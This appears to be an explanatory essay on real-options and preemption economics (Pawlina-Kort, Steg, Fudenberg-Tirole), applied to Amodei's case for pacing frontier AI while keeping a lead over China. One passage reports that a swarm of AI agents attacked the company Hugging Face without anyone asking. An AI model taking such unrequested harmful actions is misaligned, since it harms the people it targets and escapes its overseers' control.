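# Does a large technological lead restore the option to wait?

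## What is the option to wait, and how does a rival take it away?

The option to wait is the ability to postpone an irreversible step until one knows more. Economists study it mainly in investment decisions. A firm that builds a steel plant cannot get its money back, so it has a reason to wait and see how the price of steel changes before building. The value of being able to wait is called option value. A rival can destroy this value through preemption. If two firms can enter the same market and the first to enter earns more, each has a reason to enter slightly before the other, and both may enter long before either would like.

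The theory developed in the 1980s around factories and new technologies. It gained a new application when Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called on AI developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and he thinks American companies have room to slow down because they are ahead of China's. Whether a large lead restores a competitor's option to wait depends on what the option is worth and how a rival destroys it.

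### Why an irreversible step should wait

The economist Jinhua Zhao teaches the option to wait with a project that costs $84 and pays a fixed income every year forever. The income will be either $5 or $15, with even odds, and the firm learns which next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an average income of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now brings an expected gain of $16. If the firm waits and the income turns out to be $5, the project is worth only $50 and the firm keeps its $84. If the income turns out to be $15, the project is worth $150 and the firm gains $66 by investing. An even chance of gaining $66 a year from now is worth $30 today, which is more than the $16 expected from investing immediately.

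The extra $14 is a gain of $15.45 minus a cost of $1.45. The gain is the value today of avoiding an even chance of losing $34, and the cost comes from collecting the firm's average gain of $16 one year later. Economists have used similar names for the gross and net figures, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Option?*. Environmental economists measure the value of what one learns by waiting ($15.45 here), while economists who study investment measure the net gain from being able to postpone ($14). The firm does better by waiting if the net figure is positive.

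Most of this comes from the spread between good and bad news. If the income were going to be $9 or $11, the firm would invest either way, so waiting would be worth $14.55, less than the $16 from investing now. According to Zhao, waiting has value only if the payoff is uncertain, information arrives during the delay, the decision can be delayed, and the step is impossible or expensive to undo.

If the project still costs $84 and its income can still be half or one and a half times its average, waiting is better unless that average is at least $14.40 a year. An average of $14.40 makes the project worth $144, about 1.7 times its cost, so a firm that invests as soon as value exceeds cost invests too early.

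Real markets do not deliver all their news on one date. Azevedo and Paxson (2010), in *Real Options Game Models*, a survey of the field, set out the standard continuous version. A market level, such as the demand for a product, drifts at some average rate and fluctuates at random around it, and the value of the project moves with it. The uncertainty never ends, so the firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The best rule is a threshold: invest the first time the project's value reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost. The number β is greater than one and solves the equation

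½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0,

where α is the average growth rate of the market, σ its volatility (how strongly it fluctuates) and r the interest rate, which has to be higher than α.

With an interest rate of 4 percent, no average growth and a volatility of 20 percent a year, β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. The multiple rises to about 3.7 if volatility doubles and falls to about 1.4 if it halves. Growth also raises the multiple, to about 3.4 at 2 percent a year with the original volatility. A higher interest rate lowers it because future gains then count for less. Volatility raises the multiple because a waiting firm can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones, so a wider range of outcomes can only help it.

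### What an identical rival changes

Now suppose a second, identical firm can make the same investment. In the harshest case, the project is worthless to whichever firm invests second. Each firm then wants to invest before the other as long as there is any profit in it, and the mark-up over cost disappears.

Usually the market has room for both firms. The first mover has it to itself until the second joins, and then they share it. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gave the argument that nearly all later work builds on. In this model, firms have a reason to wait because the technology keeps getting cheaper, and nothing is random. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) restates the model and plots it using specific numbers, which are enough to work out every step.

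In scaled units, adopting the technology costs 100 today, and that cost falls by about 8 percent a year. A firm earns nothing without the technology, 3 a year while it alone has it, and 1.2 a year once both firms have it. The interest rate is 2 percent.

A firm whose rival has already adopted can expect only 1.2 a year and has no one left to beat, so it waits for the cost to fall and adopts in year 26.5. Going second is worth 28.3 in today's money. The first mover has the market to itself until then. If a firm could be certain that no one would adopt before it, it would adopt in its preferred year, year 15, and going first then is worth 35.8.

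| Year of first adoption | Value of going first | Value of going second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 28.3 |
| 7.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| 15 | 35.8 | 28.3 |

Suppose one firm plans to adopt in year 15. Its rival would get 28.3 by letting it go first and almost 35.8 by adopting a moment earlier, so the rival adopts earlier. The first firm anticipates this and moves its own date forward, and the rival undercuts that date in turn. The undercutting continues until year 7.2, when going first is worth exactly as much as going second. Before then, each firm would rather go second.

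So one firm adopts in year 7.2, when the technology still costs 56, though both would have preferred to be the first to adopt in year 15, when it costs 30. Azevedo and Paxson let a coin toss decide which firm goes first, and by then neither firm minds which is chosen. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation (a rent is a profit that a firm owes to its position), because the whole advantage of going first at a well-chosen date has gone. The firm that adopts in year 7.2 cannot get the 7.5 it would have gained by waiting until year 15.

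If a firm could bind itself to adopt in year 15, its rival would have no reason to preempt it. A rival that adopted just before then would have the market to itself for only a moment, because the first firm would still adopt in year 15. Adopting early would be worth about 22 to the rival, which would do better to wait until year 26.5. Jennifer Reinganum's earlier analysis assumed that firms commit to their dates in advance, and Steg points out that preemption does not arise in her version. Preemption arises when firms can change their minds. A firm whose rival has adopted first no longer wants to adopt in year 15, and the rival knows this, so it has a reason to adopt first.

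Fudenberg and Tirole state two limits to this result. Rents need not become equal when there are more than two firms, and if the gain from adopting first is small enough, two firms can both wait and adopt together at a late date. Steg's second set of numbers is an example of the second limit. Each firm now earns 0.6 a year before anyone adopts, and a lone adopter earns 2.2 instead of 3. If both wait until about year 35 and then adopt together, each gets 41.9. The most either could get by departing from this plan is 41.0, so neither has a reason to adopt early. The rush is still possible, since a firm that expects its rival to rush will want to rush too, but it is no longer the only stable outcome. A firm can therefore keep its option to wait without a lead if the first-mover advantage is small enough.

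The same logic applies in a fluctuating market, where it reduces the mark-up the first mover waits for. In the earlier case, a lone firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost. If each firm earns 40 percent of a lone firm's income once both are in, the second mover still waits for the full mark-up on its smaller income, because no rival can enter ahead of it. It therefore enters when the market would be worth five times the cost to a lone firm. Under Azevedo and Paxson's formulas, the first move comes at 1.25 times the cost, which is the preemption point, the lowest market level at which a firm would rather go first than second. At that level, the investment opportunity is worth about 6 percent of the project's cost, compared with about 20 percent if a firm were assured that no rival could go first. Some option value survives because the second mover can still choose when to enter,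 but the first mover keeps none of the advantage of going first.

### Two kinds of lead

All of this assumes that the two firms are identical. If one leads and the other lags, the undercutting may stop sooner. A laggard with higher costs needs a better market before it wants to go first. If the leader wants to act before the market gets that good, it can wait until its own preferred moment.

The leader's cost advantage, κ, is the laggard's investment cost divided by the leader's. If the laggard must spend 150 where the leader spends 100, κ is 1.5, and it will still be 1.5 after the leader has waited for five years. A head start is the time by which the laggard trails, so waiting uses it up. A leader with a head start of six months that stands still for six months has none left, unless the laggard also slows down. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert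 and colleagues find conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep rivals out, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the firm in front. But a leader that can keep rivals out by running the race cannot necessarily pause.

People who speak of a lead in AI often mean both things at once. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American edge over China is about nine times the computing power for AI, not a few months of research. Computing power is more like a cost advantage, because a developer does not lose its chips by training models more slowly. This edge is not permanent, though, and Parrack considers the objection that export controls on chips might fail while the US slows down.

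When a leader is months ahead in research, some of the laggard's progress comes from following it. The newsletter ChinaTalk calls this drafting, a term from cycling, and includes in it distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), copying proven methods, cheaper inputs and theft. An estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If that is right, a leader that slows down also slows its pursuer somewhat, so each month of waiting uses up less than a month of the lead.

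### The claim about AI

Amodei had long favoured investing in safety while continuing to build. He writes that he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to. He fears that a swarm just as badly aligned but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He therefore argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training altogether. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

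The second of these proposals depends on the lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the central passage, in which Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian ...". If the US slows by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. Amodei wants democracies to widen the lead as far as they can, because a bigger lead gives them "breathing room" to slow down. He believes that "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend).

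In investment terms, building AI of that critical capability is the irreversible step, and the lead allows a country to delay it. Delay works only if no rival overtakes the leader in the meantime, the leader chooses to wait, and the extra time makes the technology safer. Investment models assume the last two conditions, but for AI all three are open questions. In those models, a firm waits whenever waiting is more profitable, and news about the market arrives whether or not the firm does anything.

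Amodei's limit on how long a leader can wait before being overtaken is the full length of its lead. The logic of preemption implies a shorter limit, because a leader that has only a week of its lead left effectively faces an equal, and an equal rival destroys the option to wait. The usable part of a lead is therefore smaller than the whole, and nobody seems to know by how much. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better.

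Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, since a country that has never said what lead would be enough can always ask for more. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The US can do both if it widens its lead by holding its rival back with export controls and measures against distillation, which is mostly what Amodei has in mind, but not if it does so by speeding up its own progress. Qian notes that some people propose widening the lead by pushing American AI forward, with AI building AI.

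The models treat the leader as one firm making one decision, but the American lead belongs to several competing companies, which can preempt each other even when China is far behind. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, says that a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to a rival with a better model, so none wants to slow down first even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Amodei accepts the point, which is why he wants the companies to coordinate and says that some forms of coordination will need government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that a leading company can do more to pull others towards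 better safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

The last condition is Zhao's requirement that information arrive during the delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas he calls today's models a gold mine. A firm considering a steel plant can learn the price of steel just by waiting, but learning how to make AI safe takes work, and if Amodei is right about 2023, some of that knowledge comes only after capabilities have advanced.

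People disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei's November essay argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and continues to reject a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. The disagreement is partly about how quickly alignment research can move and partly about how small the risk has to become, since a year or two might well reduce a large risk greatly and still leave it far from small.

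## How can a low-cost firm wait without being overtaken?

Pawlina and Kort (2004, *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*) worked out how large a cost advantage a firm needs before it can safely wait until its preferred date to invest. They took the usual model of two firms in a fluctuating market and made the same investment more expensive for one of them.

One firm can have lower costs than another for many reasons. A firm with plenty of cash or a line of credit pays less for capital than one without, and a government guarantee also makes borrowing cheaper. Some firms are better than others at absorbing new technology. Earlier purchases can also lower the cost of adopting later technology. Pawlina and Kort cite manufacturers that bought electronically controlled equipment in the 1970s and gained little from it at first, but could then adopt microprocessors faster and at lower cost when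 they arrived in the 1980s. The model represents all these differences as a fixed ratio of costs.

### Two firms with one investment each

Both firms already sell in the same market, and each can make one irreversible investment that raises its profit. The opportunity never expires. The investment costs the leader I and the laggard κI, where κ > 1 is the leader's cost advantage.

A firm's yearly profit is the market level x multiplied by a number D, which depends on who has invested. The first digit after D is 1 if the firm itself has invested and 0 if it has not, and the second digit does the same for its rival. In one of the paper's examples, the four values are:

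| | Rival has not invested | Rival has invested |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm has not invested** | D00 = 0.5 | D01 = 0.25 |
| **Firm has invested** | D10 = 1.5 | D11 = 1 |

At a market level of 4, each firm therefore earns 2 a year at first. If one invests, its profit rises to 6 and its rival's falls to 1. Once the rival has invested too, both earn 4.

The investment costs the leader 100. The interest rate r is 5 percent, the market grows by an average of 1.5 percent a year (α), and its volatility σ is 10 percent. With these figures, β, which sets the mark-up a waiting firm requires, is about 2.32. Pawlina and Kort show the example only in graphs, so the results below are calculated from their formulas.

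### From the second move back to the first

What a firm gains by going first depends on how soon its rival will follow, so the calculation starts with the second mover. Once one firm has invested, the other faces an ordinary decision about when to invest. Investing raises its profit by (D11 − D01) for each unit of the market level. If C is the firm's own cost, which is I for the leader and κI for the laggard, it should invest when the market first reaches

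s = β/(β − 1) × C(r − α)/(D11 − D01).

At this level, the extra profit is worth β/(β − 1), or about 1.76, times the cost. If the leader invested second, it would do so at a market level of 8.21. A laggard with costs 20 percent higher (κ = 1.2) would wait until 9.85, because its threshold rises in proportion to its cost.

Before the market reaches s, going second is worth

xD01/(r − α) + (s(D11 − D01)/(r − α) − C) × (x/s)^β.

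The first part is the value of earning the low profit forever. The second is the net gain from investing at s, discounted because it comes later. The factor (x/s)^β is today's value of one dollar that arrives when the market first reaches s. If the market is now at 3, for example, a dollar that arrives when it reaches 6.16 is worth about 19 cents.

The first mover pays its cost immediately and earns the high profit until its rival joins at the rival's own threshold, s′. Going first is therefore worth

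xD10/(r − α) − C − (s′(D10 − D11)/(r − α)) × (x/s′)^β.

The last part is the profit the first mover will lose when its rival joins. This loss hurts the laggard more. If the laggard goes first, the leader joins at 8.21, but if the leader goes first, the laggard does not join until 9.85. The laggard therefore gets less time alone in the market, and it also pays more to invest.

The laggard's preemption point is where these two values first become equal. There is no neat formula for it, but solving numerically with κ = 1.2 gives about 4.77.

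The leader's preferred date is easier to find. If no one could go before it, the leader would invest when the market reached

β/(β − 1) × I(r − α)/(D10 − D00),

which is about 6.16. A firm that was the only one able to invest would use the same threshold. It may seem odd that the laggard's later entry makes no difference, since it takes profit from the leader. But the laggard joins at 9.85 whether the leader invested at 5 or at 6. The leader cannot change the loss by moving its own date, so it can ignore the loss when choosing one.

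### The lower of two thresholds

The low-cost firm invests at the laggard's preemption point or at its own preferred threshold, whichever comes first. The next table compares these two points for laggards with costs 20 and 40 percent above the leader's.

| Market level | κ = 1.2: going first | κ = 1.2: going second | κ = 1.4: going first | κ = 1.4: going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 9.3 | 37.8 |
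| 4.77 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 31.0 | 47.9 |
| 6.16 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| 7.00 | 98.9 | 91.3 | 78.9 | 83.7 |

If κ is 1.2, the leader cannot wait until 6.16, because the laggard would get nearly 83.7 by investing just before then and only 74.7 by investing second. As with identical firms, undercutting brings the leader's investment forward, in this case to 4.77, and the laggard invests at 9.85. Pawlina and Kort call this the preemptive equilibrium.

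When the undercutting stops, the leader still gains from going first, whereas neither of two identical firms would. At 4.77, going first is worth 78.1 to the leader and going second 55.6, while the laggard gets 51.0 either way, so no coin toss is needed to decide who goes first. Pawlina and Kort show that even the slightest cost advantage settles the order, provided the market starts low enough for both firms to want to wait.

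If κ is 1.4, the laggard never prefers to invest first. It does better by going second at every market level below 11.50, and at 11.50 it would invest in any case. In this sequential equilibrium, the leader waits until the market level reaches 6.16, just as it would if it alone had the right to invest. It doesn't earn a monopolist's profits, though, because the laggard joins at 11.50.

A market this slow has an even chance of rising from 4.77 to 6.16 within about nine years. The average wait is about 26 years, because the market sometimes stays low for a very long time.

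The rule also holds when the firms have the same investment cost. Dias and Teixeira (2003), in *Continuous-Time Option Games*, review a model by Joaquin and Butler in which two firms pay the same to enter a foreign market, but one has higher running costs, and the exchange rate fluctuates. The low-cost firm again enters at the lower of the two thresholds. In the original example, the high-cost firm has running costs of $21 a unit and would sometimes want to enter first. When Dias and Teixeira raise those costs to $23.50, it never does, and the low-cost firm can ignore it. Pawlina and Kort argue that a difference in future profits can usually be converted into an equivalent difference in investment cost.

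### How large an advantage is enough

Somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4, the laggard stops wanting to go first. Pawlina and Kort give an exact formula for the cut-off:

κ* = ((w^β − 1)/(β(w − 1)))^(1/(β − 1)), where w = (D10 − D01)/(D11 − D01).

At the cost κ*, the laggard's value of going first touches its value of going second at some market level but never exceeds it. The two values and their slopes are equal at that level, and these two conditions together determine the level and κ*.

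The number w compares the first-mover advantage with what the second mover gains by joining. In the example, a first mover earns 0.5 more per unit of the market level while it is alone than after both have invested, and the second mover gains 0.75 by joining, so w is 1 + 0.5/0.75, or about 1.67. The cut-off is then about 1.34, so the laggard never wants to go first if its costs are at least 34 percent higher than the leader's.

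If going first brought no advantage, w and the cut-off would both be 1. A larger first-mover advantage raises the cut-off, because the leader then needs a weaker rival to wait safely. Greater uncertainty lowers it, because the laggard then has a stronger reason to wait too.

The leader can sometimes wait for its preferred date even if κ is slightly below κ*. It only needs the laggard not to want to go first when the market reaches 6.16, even if the laggard would want to at 6.5. Steg derives the exact condition for this, which the example meets once κ reaches about 1.33. That is only slightly below κ*, but it shows that κ* is a stricter requirement than the leader has to meet.

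Most of the value of waiting comes back before κ gets that high. The next table uses the same example with the market at 3. Its fourth column compares the leader's gain from investing with the gain of a firm that no rival could preempt. This comparison leaves out the profit the leader loses when the laggard joins.

| κ | Leader invests at | Laggard joins at | Share of an unthreatened firm's gain | Value of leader | Value of laggard |
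|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.60 | 8.21 | 13% | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| 1.1 | 4.13 | 9.03 | 60% | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| 1.2 | 4.77 | 9.85 | 86% | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| 1.3 | 5.68 | 10.67 | 99% | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| 1.4 | 6.16 | 11.50 | 100% | 49.9 | 39.3 |

With identical costs, one firm invests when the extra profit from going first is worth only 1.03 times the cost, so almost none of the usual mark-up is left. A cost advantage of 10 percent restores more than half of the gain from waiting, and 20 percent restores most of it. The leader can time its investment freely only above the cut-off, but reaching that point adds little to its financial gain from waiting.

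### The threat that holds the outcome together

Pawlina and Kort's original argument for the preemptive case had a gap. They have the leader invest at 4.77 and the laggard at 9.85. This describes what happens, but Steg points out that it cannot be a full account of the firms' plans. If the leader believed that the laggard would do nothing until 9.85, it would wait for 6.16 instead of investing at 4.77.

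The leader invests early only if the laggard would otherwise go first, so the laggard's plan has to include this threat. In Steg's version, the laggard plans to invest as soon as the market enters the range where it would rather go first, which runs from 4.77 to about 7.92 when κ = 1.2. The threat is credible because, inside that range, the laggard does better by investing than by letting the leader wait. At 4.77 itself, the laggard doesn't mind which firm goes first, and Steg assumes that the leader invests first. The laggard therefore never carries out its threat, and the firms invest at the same market levels as before.

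Steg's second complaint is that several papers in this literature conclude that a firm should wait merely because going second now would be better for it than going first now. That comparison is not enough, because the best plan also depends on what the market and the rival will do next. In a later version of the paper, Steg writes that Pawlina and Kort, among others, did not check that waiting is best at every market level that matters to their results. Steg supplies the missing proof, assuming that one firm's investment never benefits the other.

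Checking every market level also reveals a risk that Pawlina and Kort did not consider. They start with a low market that has to rise before anyone invests. Suppose instead that the market is already above the range in which the laggard wants to invest first, but still below the leader's preferred threshold. This can happen if the first mover takes a lot of its rival's existing business. The leader would like to wait for the market to rise further, but the market might fall back into that range and set off a race. Steg finds that this risk can make the leader invest well before its preferred threshold, and sometimes immediately. The risk doesn't arise in the worked example, because the preferred threshold of 6.16 lies inside the range.

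The low-cost firm may not go first if the market starts inside the range. Dias and Teixeira analyze this case for two firms that choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Each invests with some probability, so the high-cost firm sometimes goes first, and sometimes both invest at once by mistake. In Pawlina and Kort's example with κ = 1.2, a market that opened at 6 would be worth 112.5 to the low-cost firm if it went first, 79.6 if it went second and 71.4 if both invested together. A cost advantage guarantees the first move if the firms can see the opportunity coming, but not if the opportunity appears suddenly in a market that is already well developed.

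### Why the laggard can gain from its own higher cost

A firm can benefit from its own cost disadvantage, which is one answer to the question in Pawlina and Kort's subtitle, *Who Benefits from Your Competitive Disadvantage?* In the table above, the laggard's value rises from 33.4 when the firms are identical to 39.3 when its costs are 40 percent higher.

The laggard earns more before the leader invests than afterwards, so it benefits when the leader waits. If the laggard's costs rise, it becomes less eager to invest first, and the leader can wait longer without being overtaken. When κ rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the higher cost reduces the laggard's value by about 0.6, but the leader's delay from 4.77 to 5.68 increases it by about 2.4.

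Once the leader has reached its preferred date, any further rise in the laggard's cost no longer delays the leader, and the laggard only pays more and joins later. The laggard's value peaks at about 39.6, when κ is about 1.33, and then declines. Even so, a laggard that could never invest would be worth 34.5 in this example, slightly more than one that was the leader's equal, because the race between equals reduces a firm's value by more than losing the ability to invest would.

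A small cost advantage can also start a race that identical firms would have avoided. Identical firms can wait and invest together only if the first-mover advantage is small enough, and in the worked example it is just too large. In a second example from the paper, the first mover's D10 is 1.33 instead of 1.5, and the firms invest together as long as κ is below about 1.12. Above that level, the laggard would take so long to follow that the leader is tempted to invest first. The laggard anticipates this and tries to invest before the leader, which starts a race. With the market at 4, the leader's value drops from about 62.8 to 58.4 as κ passes 1.12, and the laggard's drops from about 61.8 to 50.1. Extending a lead can therefore take away some of the leader's option to wait, until the lead is large enough to restore it.

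### A delay chosen for profit

A leader with a large enough cost advantage invests at 6.16 because that is the most profitable level, and it could wait longer without being overtaken. Steg proves that a firm never gains by investing while it would rather go second. With κ = 1.4, the laggard would rather go second at every level below 11.50, so it will not go first in that range, whatever the leader does.

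A leader that wanted more time for a reason other than profit could wait until the market level was just below 11.50 and still keep about 71 percent of its gain from investing. At 11.50, the laggard invests whether or not the leader has. The laggard's threshold rises in proportion to its cost, so a larger cost advantage lets the leader wait for a higher market level, but as long as the laggard can invest at all, there is still a level at which it will. A cost advantage therefore restores only a limited option to wait. A leader that cares only about profit stops waiting at its preferred date, and one with other aims can wait only until the laggard finds it worthwhile to invest regardless.

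The most profitable date for the leader to invest need not be the best one for society. Pawlina and Kort examine this for an investment that improves a product's quality, measuring the benefit to society as the firms' values plus what buyers gain beyond the price they pay. Buyers always do better if the firms invest one after the other than if they wait and invest together, because the better product arrives earlier. If the investment is cheap compared with what buyers gain, the race to invest is good for society even though it lowers the value of both firms. If the investment is expensive, delay is better for society, and a cost difference that sets off a race does harm.

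In the first case, Pawlina and Kort suggest subsidising the likely first mover instead of helping both firms equally. Subsidising one firm creates a leader, which can end the joint wait and bring the investment forward. They also calculate what identical firms in the second example would bid for a subsidy that cut the winner's cost from $120 million to $100 million. The subsidy would save the winner $7.1 million in today's money, but a firm would pay up to $10.2 million for it. The other $3.1 million is the value of being the acknowledged leader in the race that follows.

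These welfare judgements depend on what the model includes. In the model, every investment benefits buyers, so society gains from delay only by paying for the investment later. If the first step could also harm people outside the market, the leader's preferred date would not reflect that harm.

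## How large must the advantage be?

In Pawlina and Kort's example, the leader can wait for its preferred date if its rival's costs are about a third higher than its own. That figure depends mainly on how much a first mover earns while it is alone, which in the example is one and a half times what it earns after its rival joins. If it earned three times as much alone, the rival's costs would have to be about 62 percent higher. If the first mover kept the whole market forever, the rival's costs would have to be 76 percent higher, and in a very uncertain market nearly three times as high.

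### A bigger prize for going first

Pawlina and Kort plot the cut-off κ* as a curve for volatilities of 5 and 25 percent, but they don't print its values. The next table gives values calculated from the formula, and adds the 10 percent volatility of the main example and some larger first-mover advantages. The other inputs are unchanged, so each firm earns 1 per unit of the market level once both have invested, and the first mover earns D10 per unit before that.

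The last three columns give the smallest cost advantage that lets the leader invest at its preferred date. They come from raising κ until the laggard no longer wants to go first at any market level below the level at that date.

| D10 | κ*, σ = 5% | κ*, σ = 10% | κ*, σ = 25% | Smallest κ, σ = 5% | Smallest κ, σ = 10% | Smallest κ, σ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
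| 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 3.77 | 3.51 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.96 |

κ* is only slightly stricter than it needs to be when D10 is 1.5, but far too strict when D10 is 3. In the second case, a laggard whose costs are twice the leader's is below the cut-off of 2.37, so it would want to invest first at some market levels. But the lowest of these is about 3.33, and the leader prefers to invest at 2.46, so it has already invested before the laggard becomes a threat. A large first-mover advantage makes the laggard more eager to go first, but it also makes the leader want to invest sooner, so the leader needs protection for less of the market's rise.

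When D10 is 1.33, the leader can wait until its preferred market level of 7.42 if κ is at least κ* = 1.22. If κ is slightly smaller, the laggard wants to go first only in a narrow range around a market level of 6.97. A market that starts low has to pass through that range before it reaches 7.42, so the leader invests at about 6.97.

Higher volatility always lowers κ*, but only slightly. Pawlina and Kort also find that higher volatility makes it easier for two similar firms to wait and invest together. In the example with D10 at 1.5, even identical firms cannot do this at 10 percent volatility, but at 25 percent, firms whose costs differ by less than 1 percent can.

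When D10 is 3, the smallest sufficient advantage rises from 1.55 to 1.73 as volatility goes from 5 to 25 percent, even though κ* falls. Uncertainty makes the leader want to wait longer, raising its preferred level from 2.14 to 3.94, so it has to hold off its rival over a much longer stretch of the market's rise. This matters more as the first-mover advantage grows, and most when the second mover gets nothing.

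### When the winner takes everything

Suppose that a firm gains nothing by investing second, and that losing the race leaves its existing profit unchanged. In the notation of the model, D11 = D01 = D00. The second mover never invests, so the first mover earns D10 forever. If the laggard goes first, it gets

xD10/(r − α) − κI,

and if it lets the leader go first, it gets xD01/(r − α). It therefore prefers to go first as soon as the market level reaches

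κI(r − α)/(D10 − D01),

which is the level at which the investment just pays for itself. As with identical firms, a laggard with no second chance cannot hold out for more.

The leader's preferred level is still β/(β − 1) × I(r − α)/(D10 − D00). Since D01 and D00 are now equal, the laggard's preemption point is at least this high only if

κ ≥ β/(β − 1).

The leader's cost advantage must be as large as the mark-up that an unthreatened firm would wait for. With the same interest and growth rates as before, that mark-up is 1.76 at a volatility of 10 percent and 2.81 at 25 percent. No finite κ* exists in this case, because a laggard will want to go first if the market rises far enough, however high its costs.

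In a winner-take-all race, uncertainty clearly raises the required advantage, because it increases the mark-up the leader wants without changing the laggard's break-even point. In the earlier example, the laggard could still invest second, and uncertainty made that option more valuable and the laggard more patient. Here, going second is worth the same however uncertain the market is. The leader therefore needs the biggest advantage in the markets where it has the most to gain by waiting.

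A smaller advantage still preserves some of the value of waiting, as it did when the market could support both firms. The leader invests when the project is worth κ times its cost. The next table shows how much of an unthreatened firm's gain the leader keeps.

| Volatility | κ required | Gain kept if κ = 1.1 | Gain kept if κ = 1.2 | Gain kept if κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.53 | 49% | 76% | over 99% |
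| 10% | 1.76 | 39% | 64% | 95% |
| 25% | 2.81 | 24% | 41% | 73% |

At 10 percent volatility, a leader with a 20 percent cost advantage keeps 86 percent of the gain when the second mover can still share the market, and 64 percent when the winner takes the whole market.

The requirement is higher still if losing also reduces the profit the laggard already earns. With the main example's values (D10 = 1.5, D00 = 0.5 and D01 = 0.25) but no chance to join later, the laggard goes first sooner to protect that profit. The required κ is 2.20 instead of 1.76.

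### A rival the leader cannot see clearly

In the models so far, each firm knows the other's costs. Azevedo and Paxson doubt that this is realistic, since a firm is often unsure how far along its rival is. In *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) assume that each firm knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of its rival's. Their model is also a race in which the loser gets nothing. They find that the best time to invest can fall anywhere between the break-even point and the time a firm with no rival would choose, depending on that distribution.

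A short calculation shows why. A firm that waits for a better market earns more if it gets to invest, but it also runs a greater risk that its rival goes first. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in the market level it waits for reduces its chance of still being first by h percent. Its best plan is then to invest when the project is worth

(β + h)/(β + h − 1)

times its cost. If h is zero, this is the usual mark-up, or 1.76 at a volatility of 10 percent. If h is 1, the firm waits for 1.43 times its cost, and if h is 5, for only 1.16 times.

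The leader's timing now depends on what it believes about its rival. Even a firm with a huge advantage will hurry if it thinks its rival might be nearly its equal. Waiting for its preferred date is completely safe only if it can rule out every rival whose costs are less than 1.76 times its own, since no sensible rival invests below its break-even point. Learning that a rival is weak is therefore valuable to the leader, and may also benefit the rival. In Pawlina and Kort's model, the laggard was better off when the leader knew the laggard was too weak to be a threat and therefore delayed.

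Sometimes only one firm is uncertain about its rival's cost. Leung and Kwok's *Patent-investment games under asymmetric information* models an established firm and a possible entrant competing for the patent on a substitute product. The entrant knows what it would cost the established firm to bring the product to market, but the established firm knows only the distribution of the entrant's cost.

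A leader may not know whether it has a rival. Ekström and Wang (2024), in *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation*, study two players who watch the same market and each assign some probability to having an active competitor. The longer a player watches a rising market without anyone investing, the less likely it thinks a competitor is. It can therefore become more patient without gaining a cost advantage.

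If costs are identical, the player who thinks competition is less likely waits longer. In many cases, the value of its position is an average of the value of having no rival and the value of going second, weighted by the probability of each. If the second mover gets nothing, a 50% chance of a rival halves the value of waiting.

Their formulas also show when the players begin to act. In a winner-take-all market with 10 percent volatility, two players with the same costs and beliefs hold off until the project is worth about 1.14 times its cost if each thinks there is an even chance of a competitor, and until about 1.41 times if each puts the chance at 10 percent. From then on, each invests with some probability whenever the market reaches a new high. A player certain that it had no rival would wait for 1.76 times the cost, and one certain that it had an identical rival would invest at the break-even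 point. A 10 percent chance of competition therefore cuts the margin over cost that a player waits for by almost half, from 76 percent to about 41 percent.

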